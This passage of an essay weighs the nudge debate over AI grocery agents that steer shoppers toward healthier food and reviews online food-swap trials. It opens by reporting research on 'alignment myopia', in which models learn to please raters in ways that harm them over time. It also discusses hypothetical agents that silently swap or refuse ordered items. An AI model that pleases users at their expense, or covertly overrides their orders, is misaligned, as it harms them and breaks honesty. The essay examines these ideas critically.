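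Developers may be building the same neglect into AI. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, object to the usual way of training language models, in which people rate or compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These ratings record how satisfied someone is at that moment. Responses that satisfy people in the moment can harm them when repeated for months, so a model trained on the ratings may learn to please people in ways that harm them. The researchers call this narrow focus on immediate satisfaction "alignment myopia".

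A grocery agent could develop the problem if its developer rewarded it for baskets that customers liked. Suppose a shopper opens one bag of crisps a week and scores each bag 0.4 when she opens it. The agent would receive 20.8 units of approval in a year. Counting the full harm, she would be 312 units worse off, but none of her scores would reflect that. If the agent offered lower-salt swaps and they annoyed her, the same training would teach it to stop offering them.

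Developers of the recommendation systems behind video and social media sites first optimised them for clicks and views, then noticed that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests. Many switched to "long-term value", which in practice usually meant whether people kept using the platform. A grocer that made the same switch could learn that a customer was still ordering a year later without learning whether her diet was healthy.

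Denton and colleagues write about conversation rather than shopping, and none of their evidence shows that grocery agents worsen diets. It includes cancer specialists who gradually lost expertise after using AI for a year, and people who grow dependent on chatbots for comfort. Food would be easier to monitor in one respect, since an agent can add up the salt in each week's basket, whereas researchers struggle to measure a slow decline in someone's judgement or to trace it to a model's behaviour.

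Even if ratings are a poor guide, that alone doesn't justify having the agent promote health. Denton and colleagues don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare, which they accept would raise questions of paternalism because standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. They ask developers to state whose welfare a system serves, over what period and by which values. A developer could have the agent consider a longer period while leaving the values to the shopper. For example, the agent could show the shopper a summary of the salt in her groceries every three months, ask whether she was happy with it, and learn from that answer instead of from the weekly scores.

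### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains this test in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. If an agent's steering helps a person reach a goal she already holds, or resist a temptation she wants to resist, she will judge herself better off and have little reason to object. Many people have such goals about food, so an agent may steer them toward those goals.

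Sunstein compares this kind of help to satellite navigation, which lets the driver choose the destination and only suggests a better route. He calls it paternalism about means, not ends. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman reply, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, that drivers nearly always choose to use GPS, and ask whether consulting a map would also be paternalism. If a shopper has asked for less salt, the two sides disagree mostly about whether to call the agent's help paternalism. But if she has never mentioned salt, an agent that steers her toward less of it is choosing her goal as well as the means.

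Sunstein sorts nudges into three kinds of case, and in two of them people would welcome the nudge both before and after it happened. In one, people have clear goals before the nudge. His example is Meredith, who wants to lose weight without giving up the foods she enjoys, and is glad when restaurants start to print calorie counts. In the other, people know that they lack self-control, like Joan, a student who would like to drink less but finds it hard.

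He thinks cases like Joan's are common. He asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, whether they had "any issue of self-control". Seventy per cent agreed, though only 15 per cent did so strongly. This is weak support for steering their grocery choices. He began the question by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, large or small, and it covered smoking, drinking and saving as well as eating, so those who agreed may not have had food in mind. People who admit to a problem also don't necessarily want software to act on it.

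The third kind of case is the most awkward for the test. Gretchen knows what is in the high-calorie lunches at her employer's cafeteria and likes them. Her employer rearranges the food so that salad and fruit are easiest to reach, and she starts choosing those and likes them just as much. She would have judged herself well off under either arrangement, so the employer can't use her judgement to choose between them. Sunstein concedes this and says such cases require looking directly at welfare or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. He adds that the test still rules out some nudges, and that this one would fail if Gretchen disliked the salad. Sugden (2018) argues in *Better off, as judged by themselves* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase.

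The June shopper could belong to any of the three groups. If she still wants less salt, she is like Meredith, or like Joan if she also finds crisps hard to resist. If she no longer cares about salt and would be content with whichever crisps arrived, she is like Gretchen, so an agent can't justify a swap by saying she didn't mind it. A silent substitution is the hardest to justify, because a shopper who doesn't know about the change can't judge whether it was good for her.

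### Choice engines

Standard nudges also reach people who don't need them. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) reviews evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average participant in one large study would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A label could therefore improve the average diet and still do harm overall, if it made food less enjoyable for people who were already eating sensibly and only shamed the rest.

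Sunstein's remedy is a "choice engine", which recommends one or more options based on what a person tells it about herself and what she wants. A laptop buyer, for example, might specify a price below $1,200, a weight below three pounds and a battery that lasts eight hours. The grocery assistants of 2026 broadly fit this description. With enough information, such a system could offer lower-salt crisps to a shopper who struggles with crisps without changing its recommendations to shoppers who don't, and all of them would remain free to buy what they liked.

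How much freedom shoppers keep depends on the engine's design. Sunstein's examples are about retirement plans, but they also apply to buying crisps. An engine that only lists options need not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one might ask "are you sure?" or require several clicks before adding salted crisps to the basket. A highly paternalistic one would forbid them or make them extremely difficult to buy. Sunstein generally favours a high degree of freedom, because people care about different things.

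Sunstein warns that an AI choice engine might share human biases or have new ones that nobody can anticipate. Companies might also use it to exploit their customers' ignorance, much as an employer's engine might enrol workers in a pension plan with high fees. In *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities*, Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that AI might increase the harm people do to their future selves. An agent that can identify which shopper gives in to crisps on Friday nights can just as easily offer her a discount on them. Sunstein wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

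Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends choice engines against the charge that they are illiberal. He starts from the liberal thinkers John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who based much of their case for free choice on the claim that people know their own circumstances better than officials do. Sunstein argues that AI can supply missing information and correct for biases while respecting people's autonomy and dignity, and that personalisation helps it do so. He also says that illiberal AI "is not merely imaginable; it is in place".

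Brendan McCord objects, in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, that Mill also valued choosing because people develop judgement by using it. A person who accepts the engine's advice for ten years may still have every option but lose the ability to evaluate them. McCord also asks who decides what a shopper would want if she were well informed and unbiased. In practice the engine decides, so by following its advice she may be moving closer to its model of her rather than to anything she worked out for herself.

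McCord's worry about lost judgement applies to delegation in general. An agent that reorders the usual crisps also spares the shopper from thinking about them, perhaps more completely than one that suggests a swap and waits for her reply. His question about who defines the ideal shopper is harder for Sunstein to answer, because an agent can't tell from the order history whether a liking for salt is a bias or a taste.

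### Overriding the shopper's choice

Sunstein would nearly always leave the final choice to the shopper, but the philosopher Sarah Conly sometimes would not. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, cites her book *Against Autonomy* (2013) as a defence of government paternalism even where a choice harms nobody else. Conly starts from the same evidence of human error as the libertarian paternalists: people often choose means that defeat their own ends, such as smoking when they want a long life. She thinks respect for autonomy matters, but not enough to justify leaving people to do themselves serious harm when a law could prevent it. She would ban cigarettes, and she defended New York City's attempt to limit the size of sugary drinks.

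She sets four conditions for a measure: it must serve the person's own long-term goals, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be the most efficient way to achieve its aim. An agent applying her view could refuse to buy cigarettes for a user who wanted to live to old age. It would have a much weaker case for refusing one bag of crisps, because the benefit is tiny. The case for refusing a year's supply of salty ready meals to someone with dangerously high blood pressure would fall in between.

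Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that coercion becomes easier to justify when all or most people err, and that nudges often do better when people differ. The snack example can show why. Suppose 100 shoppers order crisps. Some lose 6 units of welfare from each bag, like the shopper with strong present bias, and the others gain 5. A general warning puts off half of those who gain but only a tenth of those who lose. A well-targeted swap puts off half of those who lose and a tenth of those who gain. Refusing the order stops everyone. If shoppers who go without crisps neither gain nor lose, the total change in welfare is as follows.

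| Way of steering | 30 of the 100 lose from crisps | 80 of the 100 lose from crisps |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −157 | −2 |
| Targeted swap | +55 | +230 |
| Refusal | −170 | +380 |

Refusal does best only in the second group, where most people are making a mistake. Crisps are probably closer to the first group, since so many customers in the American grocery experiment kept their original baskets. Cigarettes are a better candidate for refusal, because a large share of smokers say they want to quit.

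The numbers also hold only if refusal works. Conly defends laws, which apply to every shop at once and which voters can repeal. A single agent's refusal would often fail her requirement that a measure be effective, because the shopper could order the same crisps from another app.

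## Arguments for following the user's instructions

Many critics of paternalism would object to an agent that refused to order a shopper's crisps, even if the refusal led her to eat more healthily, because they believe she should decide what she eats.

### Whose decision it is

In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that the paternalist's motive is what makes paternalism wrong. On her account, someone acts paternalistically when they substitute their judgement for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because they think their own is better. This can be disrespectful even if the paternalist uses no force and is right about what would be good for the other person. An agent that replaced a shopper's crisps because its designers thought she chose badly would be acting paternalistically, while a shop that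 stopped stocking them because few people bought them would not.

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Groll distinguished two ways of taking someone's wishes seriously. One is to weigh them, perhaps heavily, when working out what would be best for her. The other is to let them settle the matter, without considering what would be best for her. When the decision is hers, respect requires the second. An agent that marks crisps down for harm the user neglected does only the first. It may still buy the crisps, but only because her order outweighed its estimate of the harm.

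The June shopper gave two instructions that both express her will, so respect alone doesn't tell the agent which to follow. Respect also has little bearing on a request for "a couple of other things for dinner", where the customer has asked the agent to use its judgement. The objection is strongest when an agent overrides a clear order from someone who never mentioned health. It is stronger in that case than against a cafeteria director, who has to lay out one counter for everybody.

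Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to the way nudges work. Their 2010 paper, quoted in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), defines autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Telling a shopper that one packet has a third less salt leaves her in control, since she can accept or reject the reason. Listing that packet first because shoppers rarely scroll down affects her choice even if she has no reason to want it. Hausman and Welch call this use of flaws in decision-making "shaping" and say it risks circumventing a person's will.

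Supporters of nudging reply that any ranking shapes choices. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus thinks this stretches the idea of design too far. Many old cities have layouts that nobody planned, and in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025) he compares calling them urban planning to calling uncharted rainforest garden architecture. Similarly, a list of crisps sorted by price affects how much salt people eat, but nobody sorted it for that purpose.

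Infante and colleagues raise a harder problem for Hausman and Welch. Hunger, habit and product placement affect everyone's choices. If each of these circumvents a shopper's will, then her will seems to belong to an inner self that ordinary psychology doesn't affect.

### The search for a perfectly rational shopper

Infante and colleagues call this imaginary figure the "inner rational agent" and argue that the case for nudging depends on it too. Thaler and Sunstein judge people's choices against the ones those people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Working out those ideal choices by removing the errors from a person's actual decisions is called preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that people often have no consistent underlying preference to find.

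In an experiment with coffee mugs, some students received a mug and said what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the first group and $3.12 for the second. The difference looks irrational, because being given a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

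Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, intelligence and self-control, and he remembers every published fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth, and they know of no method of reasoning that is guaranteed to give him an answer. If he can't rank the two, he makes no error by choosing, as Joe does, whichever is displayed more prominently.

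Even if a fully rational person must have a settled preference, SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by adopting one, arbitrarily if necessary. Nobody would know which one he had adopted, and it would hardly be a preference that Joe already had. An agent that tried to buy what a shopper would want if she were perfectly rational could likewise have no way to tell what that was, and would probably rely on its designers' views about salt instead.

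Some choices are plainly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that paying more than necessary for identical electricity is one, because people can safely be assumed to prefer the lower price. A grocery agent could similarly find a shopper the same crisps for less. But reduced-salt crisps are a different product, and the shopper may not like them as much.

The critique doesn't show that her orders reveal what she really wants, either, since her "usual" may also depend on where a shop once displayed it. An agent that follows the order doesn't presume to know her better than she knows herself, but it can't claim to have found her true preference.

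### Do people want help with their diets?

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds that Thaler and Sunstein use two meanings of making people better off "as judged by themselves". One is based on the judgement people would make if they were ideally rational. It covers a man Sugden calls Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believes that he eats sensibly and then has a heart attack. Bill may have been wrong about his diet, but he didn't think so before the heart attack, and it would be odd to say that he wanted a nudge.

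On the second meaning, people admit that they are acting against their better judgement. Thaler took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, and they thanked him for it. Sugden agrees that the guests wanted the nudge, but doubts that many people think their diets go against their better judgement.

To explain why, he imagines asking Jane, who is seriously overweight and knows what dietitians advise, why she usually picks cake over fruit. Jane admits to a lack of self-control in only one of the eight answers he imagines. In others, she says that she doesn't care about living to a great age, that she'll eat better when she is older, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that experts keep changing their advice. Many of these answers may reflect a bias, but in all of them Jane thinks that she is choosing well and that the experts' advice doesn't suit her.

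Sugden then rewrites the answer about self-control. In the new version, Jane has resolved not to eat cake very often, but she eats it when she is in the mood and doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. The June shopper may have meant "less salt" in the same relaxed way. If so, buying crisps is consistent with her instruction, and an agent that enforced it strictly would misunderstand her.

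Sunstein answers that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and that the test is meant to limit it. He cites majorities in several countries who approve of nudges toward healthier living, along with his own survey on self-control. He concedes that when people would be content with either of two outcomes, as Gretchen was with either kind of lunch, their own judgement doesn't settle which is better.

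Sugden replies that even people's contentment afterwards may not be stable. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises its benefits. Sugden points out that Thomas might then read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. Similarly, a shopper might be content with reduced-salt crisps until she tasted a friend's salted ones.

He also objects that Sunstein's survey set a very low bar, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He isn't satisfied by approval of nudges in general, since people may think that others need them. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, which has a "panic button" that blocks gamblers from their accounts for a time. The button led to about 3,000 lockouts a week,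 or one for every 900 users.

The American grocery experiment comes close to the test Sugden wants. Many customers gave up the option to exchange food, which suggests that demand for such restrictions is much higher than his betting figures imply. However, customers who had changed their minds were the least likely to accept the offer. Sugden admits that he hasn't explored the data on self-control, and Sunstein calls his own survey preliminary. A shopping agent doesn't need to know what share of the public wants help, because it can ask its user.

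Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, offers what may be the best defence of nudging against this critique. He concedes that there is no inner rational agent and drops the claim that nudges rely only on people's own judgements. Instead, he justifies nudges with rules of thumb, such as that fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse and that it is good to be healthier. These rules don't hold for everyone, which makes them a questionable basis for coercion, but he thinks they justify putting the fruit in front because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

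Hausman's argument also depends on the premise that mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit. Jane might answer that it tastes better. He also acknowledges that it is debatable whether the nudger has the authority to promote people's health. That authority is easiest to grant when a shopper has left the choice open. An agent asked for any soup could reasonably use "less salt is usually better" to choose between two similar ones. If the shopper names a brand, the rule may still be true, but she hasn't asked the agent to apply it.

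### What an agent can know about one person

General rules of thumb don't account for how the effect of a swap varies from person to person. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the scattered knowledge that people use in running their own affairs. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) makes a similar argument about policymakers who want to correct people's mistakes. It lists six things that these policymakers would need to know, some of which a personal agent could learn from years of a user's orders.

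| What the planner must know | What an order history could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person's true preferences | What she buys at different prices | How much she enjoys it, and who else eats it |
| How strong each bias is | How her last-minute orders differ from planned ones | Whether the last-minute orders were for guests |
| How she already restrains herself | Patterns such as crisps only on Fridays | Rules she keeps elsewhere, such as cooking without salt |
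| How her biases interact | Very little | Mistaken beliefs that offset each other |
| Whether outside help weakens her restraint | Changes in her orders after swaps begin | What she starts to eat at work |
| How people differ | A great deal about this one customer | Differences within her household |

The agent's biggest advantage, shown in the last row, is that it can treat each customer separately. It could also fill some of the other gaps by asking who the crisps are for, or by connecting to her other shopping accounts.

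An agent can easily misjudge how much restraint a shopper already exercises. Suppose she wants two bags of crisps a week but would buy five if she shopped while hungry, so she orders only after dinner and buys two. An agent that had learned from other customers that three bags in five were bought on impulse might cut her order to one, even though she had already avoided the impulse purchases.

Biases can cancel out, so correcting only one of them can make a choice worse. Suppose a bag of crisps gives a shopper 10 units of pleasure and does 8 units of later harm, leaving her 2 units better off. Because of present bias, she gives later harm only 0.6 of its full weight (β = 0.6), but she also overestimates the harm at about 13.3 units. When she decides, the harm feels like 0.6 × 13.3, or 8 units, and she correctly buys the crisps. An agent that detected only the present bias would deduct 0.4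 × 8, or 3.2 units, from her 2-unit gain and wrongly conclude that the bag was bad for her, even though it had estimated that bias correctly.

Rizzo and Whitman add that advocates of paternalism tend to overlook the opposite bias. They cite research by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, who found that some consumers give too much weight to the future and later regret having denied themselves pleasures. An agent that only steered shoppers toward less salt could not help such a person and might make her worse off.

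Even with more data, an agent may never learn how much pleasure a shopper would give up for a small improvement in her health. If Infante and colleagues are right, she may not have a preference until she thinks about it. Rizzo and Whitman expect policymakers who lack such knowledge to substitute their own preferences for other people's. An agent that inferred a shopper's priorities from her orders might do the same, though its estimates would look more precise.

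An agent that can't tell whether crisps are worth the harm to a shopper also can't assume that buying them is best for her. Its uncertainty therefore supports a presumption in favour of her choices, which good evidence could overturn. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, also starts from a "working presumption" when he advises regulators on how far to defer to people's choices. The two sides of the debate differ largely over how much evidence it takes to set the presumption aside.

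In a passage that Rizzo and Whitman quote, Hayek says that a person's knowledge is of use only if decisions are left to him "or are made with his active cooperation". This leaves room for a shopping agent to help, because the agent, unlike a sugar tax, can ask for the user's cooperation.

### Learning from one's own choices

Rizzo and Whitman warn that people may stop restraining themselves once someone else does it for them. A shopper whose agent quietly limits the salt in her groceries might stop reading labels and then eat more salt in restaurants.

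In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens worried that nudges could leave people with fragmented selves, acting in some settings in ways that don't fit their wider preferences. A person might eat well only where someone has arranged the food to encourage it, without caring any more about her health. Steering could create such a split between what a shopper eats and what she values if she has never wanted less salt, though it could narrow an existing split if she has asked for help.

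Koralus is more concerned about millions of people making most of their decisions through AI. He accepts that they will need help, because modern life presents more choices than anyone can consider. But he thinks societies discover what works when many people try different things and adjust to the results, as in markets and science. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works at the time, and if AI systems filter most choices through the same model, people get fewer chances to find out that it is wrong.

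His main example is pensions. When employers provided a pension that required few decisions, it made sense for workers to accept what they were given. After reforms required workers to plan more, the same habit hurt them, and the older system had probably left them less able to adapt. Something similar could happen with food if an agent followed one year's dietary advice when shopping for millions of people and the advice later changed.

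Koralus argues from examples like this one and doesn't measure whether steered people learn less. Diet is also hard to learn about from experience. People soon find out whether they like a brand of crisps, but Bill had no warning for years that his diet was harming him. The first clear consequence of a bad diet may be a heart attack, so leaving people to learn from the consequences is a poor approach.

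Someone who delegates the buying can still decide what she is aiming for, check what arrives and adjust her instructions, which is how people learn to manage any kind of help. This answers the obvious objection to both Koralus and McCord, that she has already given up the practice of choosing, although the objection is largely true of items like eggs.

Silent steering makes it harder for users to learn from the results of their choices. Suppose a user orders salted crisps each week, the agent secretly sends low-salt ones, and her blood pressure falls. She may conclude that salted crisps do her no harm and eat more of them elsewhere. If the agent had bought what she ordered, or told her about the swap, she could have drawn a more accurate conclusion. This objection therefore applies much more strongly to hidden changes than to visible ones.

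### Information, questions and warnings

An agent can follow a shopper's instructions and still give her information. It can tell her how much salt is in her basket, correct her if she thinks a ready meal is low in salt, and point out that her usual brand has changed its recipe. Hausman and Welch would count all of this as rational persuasion if the agent gave her accurate reasons and left her to judge them. Jane's agent could order the cake after telling her that her relatives' long lives are weak evidence about her own diet.

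Koralus recommends that AI agents ask users questions. He thinks a judgement is a person's own if it would survive the relevant questions they might consider, whoever raises them. In his example, he is in a hurry and orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which he would also choose after careful thought. A large sign showing what is most popular in his area might make him fear missing out and order something else. Although the sign gives him more information, it leads him to a choice he wouldn't endorse on reflection. His model for a good AI agent is a philosophy tutor, who raises the important questions and accepts that the student may reach a different answer.

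The wording of a question can also steer the user. "Many people want to eat less salt. Do you?" would have the fault that Sugden found in Sunstein's survey. "Are you sure you want these?" hints at the expected answer, especially if the agent never asks it about healthy foods. For the June order, the agent might ask, "In January you asked for less salt. Should that apply to your usual crisps and ready meals?" This would remind her of a request she may have forgotten and leave both answers open.

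People delegate their shopping partly to save attention, and questions and warnings also take it up. An agent that asked about all 40 items in a basket would be useless, but one question about a standing instruction could settle dozens of later purchases. Koralus doubts that anyone would buy an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked. An honest agent might warn a user with high blood pressure once that the ready meals in her order contain far more salt than her doctor advised. If she still wants them, it buys them and doesn't try to wear her down by repeating the warning every week.

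## Offering a healthier swap and waiting for an answer

An agent can go beyond a warning and offer the June shopper a reduced-salt alternative to her usual crisps, which stay in the basket unless she accepts the swap. Several research groups have tested such offers in online supermarkets. Shoppers mostly liked the idea but turned down most of the swaps.

### How software finds a swap

The software has to find healthier products that are similar enough to the shopper's original choice. *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases* (Forwood, Ahern and colleagues, 2015) used a simulated British supermarket with about 11,000 products. When a shopper picked a food, the program searched the same virtual shelf for products within 10 per cent of its weight and price that had at least 100 kilojoules (24 calories) less per 100 grams. If it found more than two, it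 showed two at random. Someone who picked Maltesers might see a Crunchie bar.

Products on the same shelf can have different uses. *A randomised experiment of health, cost and social norm message frames* (Bunten, Porter and colleagues, 2021) used similar rules, and its program sometimes offered salsa to people who had chosen crisps. A human expert can avoid such mistakes. In *Behavioral Spillovers from Promoting Healthier Consumer Choices* (Barløse, Eliaz and colleagues, 2024), a dietitian helped choose replacements for 78 common foods on an Israeli grocery website. The replacement for jasmine rice was basmati, another white rice, rather than brown rice. But 78 foods are a tiny part of a supermarket's range. A current language model could probably tell that salsa is no substitute for crisps, though none of these trials used one to choose swaps.

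Offering only similar products limits the benefit. If Forwood's shoppers had accepted every offer, they would have bought only about 6 per cent less energy. Less similar swaps, such as fruit instead of biscuits, could cut energy further, but shoppers were already less likely to accept the offers that cut it the most.

A rule based on one nutrient can also make another worse. *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions* (Koutoukidis, Jebb and colleagues, 2019) reports that shoppers who saw products listed in order of saturated fat bought less fat but got a larger share of their energy from sugar, mostly because the desserts with less saturated fat tended to have more sugar. *Effectiveness of an online food shopping intervention to reduce salt purchases* (Wu, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) describes an intervention that guarded against this by suggesting only products that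 had less salt and scored at least as well on Australia's general health rating. An agent acting on "less salt" would need a similar check and a limit on how much extra a swap could cost.

Forwood and colleagues also varied the timing, making some offers as soon as a shopper chose a product and others at checkout. The odds of acceptance were 22 per cent higher for the immediate offers, perhaps because people felt less committed to something they had only just picked. An agent that builds the whole basket can't easily copy this, because the shopper first sees the crisps when she reviews the order. She might be less attached to a packet that software chose, or she might skip the offers to get the shopping done.

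### How often shoppers accept

Forwood and colleagues analysed the baskets of 720 people who had shopped for 12 foods on a list. People in the swap groups received about four offers each and typically accepted one, while 47 per cent accepted none. The swap groups' food did not have significantly less energy per gram than the control group's. Shoppers accepted 36 per cent of the swaps for pasta, rice and noodles, but 19 per cent of those for crisps and similar snacks.

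Mentioning calories may have put people off, so Bunten and colleagues told some shoppers that the swap had fewer calories, others that it was cheaper and others that it was more popular. The wording made no significant difference. Across all three groups, shoppers accepted 13 per cent of the offers, which reduced the energy in their baskets by about 0.9 per cent.

Forwood and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if people agreed to receive swaps or had them imposed, but the two versions differed only in the introduction. One read "Please shop using the website and give us feedback", and the other began "Your task is to shop". Nobody in either version could decline the offers in advance. Agreement made no difference to how many swaps people accepted, though the "consented" groups rated the shopping experience about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale. We can therefore learn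 little from the trial about a shopper who, like the one in January, has asked for help in her own words.

Koutoukidis and colleagues compared swaps with a change in the order of products among 1,088 British shoppers. Without either, saturated fat supplied 25.7 per cent of the energy in shoppers' baskets. Offering swaps cut that figure by 2.0 percentage points, while listing the products with the least saturated fat first cut it by 5.0. Combining the two achieved little more than the new order alone. The order might have mattered less if people had been spending their own money, since some probably hurried through the task and took whatever was near the top. Swaps had a smaller effect but were more open, because shoppers knew that someone was suggesting a change, whereas nobody explained the new order.

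### Swaps shown with health grades

Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, had more success. In May and June 2025, they recruited 1,201 American adults to shop once a week for three weeks in a simulated store with 5,550 products. Each person had a $50 budget. To encourage realistic choices, the researchers told participants that 25 of them would receive the groceries they picked, though the winners got money instead. Everyone shopped normally on the first visit. For the next two, the researchers randomly assigned them to be offered health swaps, climate swaps, both or neither.

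In the health group, every product carried a nutrition grade from A to F. When shoppers tried to add a product graded C, D or F, the store showed them up to eight similar products graded A or B. The average basket started at 57.7 on a healthiness scale from 1 to 100. Compared with the control group, the health swaps raised that score by 4.7 points and the combined swaps raised it by 4.0. Even the climate swaps raised it by 2.4, because foods with a smaller carbon footprint also tended to be healthier. Grummon and colleagues cite a study of people's diets in which each 2-point improvement was associated with a 14 per cent lower risk of cardiovascular disease. That study observed what people ate over time, so a similar gain in a simulated basket might not bring the same benefit.

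The health swaps significantly reduced sugar and saturated fat, but the drop in sodium was small enough to be due to chance. An agent that treated a request for "less salt" as one for healthier food in general might therefore leave the shopper's salt intake about the same.

Accepted swaps can't explain most of the 4.7 points. Shoppers in the health group received an average of 2.3 offers per visit and accepted 27 per cent of them, which comes to about 0.6 swaps in a basket of 11.3 items. To raise the basket's average by 4.7 points on their own, the swaps would each have had to improve a product's score by

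4.7 × 11.3 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 86 points

on a scale that only goes up to 100. If each swap improved the score by 20 points, swaps would account for about 1.1 of the 4.7. The grades may explain much of the rest, because shoppers could see them before choosing and avoid the products that triggered an offer. Some people may also have remembered an earlier offer and picked the healthier product directly. Grummon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, since everyone who got swaps also saw grades.

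Jansen, van Kleef and Van Loo (2021), in *The use of food swaps to encourage healthier online food choices*, did separate them. They asked 550 Dutch adults to choose a breakfast cereal, crackers, a pizza and a muesli bar, and varied whether people saw grades, swap offers, both or neither. On their scale, where lower is healthier, the control group's four products scored a total of 18.0. Swap offers reduced the total by 9.6 points, and grades reduced it by 3.3.

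This result suggests that swaps can have a larger effect than grades, but the set-up favoured swaps. Each category had six products, and anyone who didn't pick the healthiest one was offered it. The researchers also removed prices and brand names, so nobody had to pay more for a swap, and brand loyalty probably mattered less. In a full-sized store, where most products never trigger an offer, grades have more chances to influence people than swaps do.

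Participants who saw Grummon's swaps and grades also reported more guilt, shame and worry than the control group, though the effect was small (about 0.2 standard deviations). They reported no more pride or reassurance. Some scholars consider such feelings a drawback of the policy, while others consider them an appropriate response to useful information. A shopper who has asked for less salt may accept a little guilt as part of the help, but one who has never mentioned salt would be feeling guilty about a goal someone else chose.

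Even so, 85 per cent of the participants who answered approved of stores offering health swaps. In the trial by Koutoukidis and colleagues, 76 per cent of the people in the swap groups wanted the feature in their usual shopping, although those who got swaps alone had typically accepted only 14 per cent of them. Support was lower in the study by Jansen and colleagues, at 54 per cent. People can like the feature and still refuse most of the offers, because refusing takes little effort and an occasional offer is useful. But approving of being asked doesn't show that they want the healthier products.

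### Swaps in real shops

Barløse and colleagues tested swaps on people buying their own groceries. For four months in 2019, shoppers in the treatment group saw a prompt whenever they added one of 78 less healthy foods to their baskets. The prompt listed alternatives, with their prices and the reason each was healthier. Among about 8,400 shoppers, the healthier versions' share of purchases in the relevant categories rose from 21 to 25 per cent. Most shoppers saw prompts in only a few categories, but where a prompt appeared, it more than tripled purchases of the healthier version.

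About a third of the increase came from people who started adding the healthier version without a prompt. In the three months after the prompts stopped, about a quarter of the total effect remained.

The prompts may have backfired for some shoppers, which the average result doesn't show. The researchers used each person's past shopping to predict how strongly they would respond, then compared the top and bottom quarters. In the top quarter, shoppers who got prompts also bought less junk food and more fibre among products that the prompts didn't cover. In the bottom quarter, shoppers who got prompts bought more junk food and products with more saturated fat. They also spent longer shopping, chose cheaper products and switched supermarkets more often.

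Barløse and colleagues suggest that these shoppers felt guilty about refusing, suspected a marketing trick or had too much information to take in at once. To test the guilt explanation, they looked at people who had a history of putting junk food in the basket and taking it out again. Those people accounted for much of the bargain hunting, but this doesn't explain why anyone would buy more junk food. The statistical method is also better at detecting a change in habits than at measuring its size.

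Forwood and colleagues had looked for the same problem and not found it. The last item on the study's shopping list was a treat to eat straight away, and people who had received swap offers chose treats that were no less healthy than the control group's. But the study compared whole groups, so it could have missed opposite reactions that cancelled out. An agent can see how each shopper reacts, so it can stop making offers to someone who keeps refusing swaps and starts buying more chocolate.

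The trial by Wu and colleagues comes closest to the June shopper's situation. They recruited 185 Australians with high blood pressure who bought groceries online, and gave half of them a browser extension that suggested lower-salt alternatives. When a whole category was salty, the extension advised shoppers to reconsider buying from it. Over 12 weeks, the extension group's packaged food contained 204 milligrams (about 16 per cent) less sodium per 1,000 calories than the control group's. The effect was as large in the last month as in the first.

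As in Grummon's trial, people accepted few swaps. They made swaps in about a third of their shopping sessions and averaged about two in those sessions, or roughly 0.7 per session overall. The warnings may have put them off some products altogether, and they also received fortnightly emails about controlling their blood pressure. The researchers found no change in blood pressure, but they had planned to recruit nearly 2,000 people to detect one, so the result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

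An ordinary customer might pay less attention to the suggestions than these shoppers did. They had a medical reason to want less salt, and most candidates who started the five-week trial run didn't qualify for the main study. Some hadn't bought enough groceries, and others had never installed the extension.

### Advice from a chatbot

A shopping agent could also discuss food with its user, in the hope of persuading her where a pop-up had failed. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could improve people's diets in this way. For seven weeks in 2024, 81 people recorded their meals in an app and used one of three chatbots. The first sent standard summaries of their diets. The second used a language model to make those messages sound more natural, and the third added counselling about problems such as stress eating.

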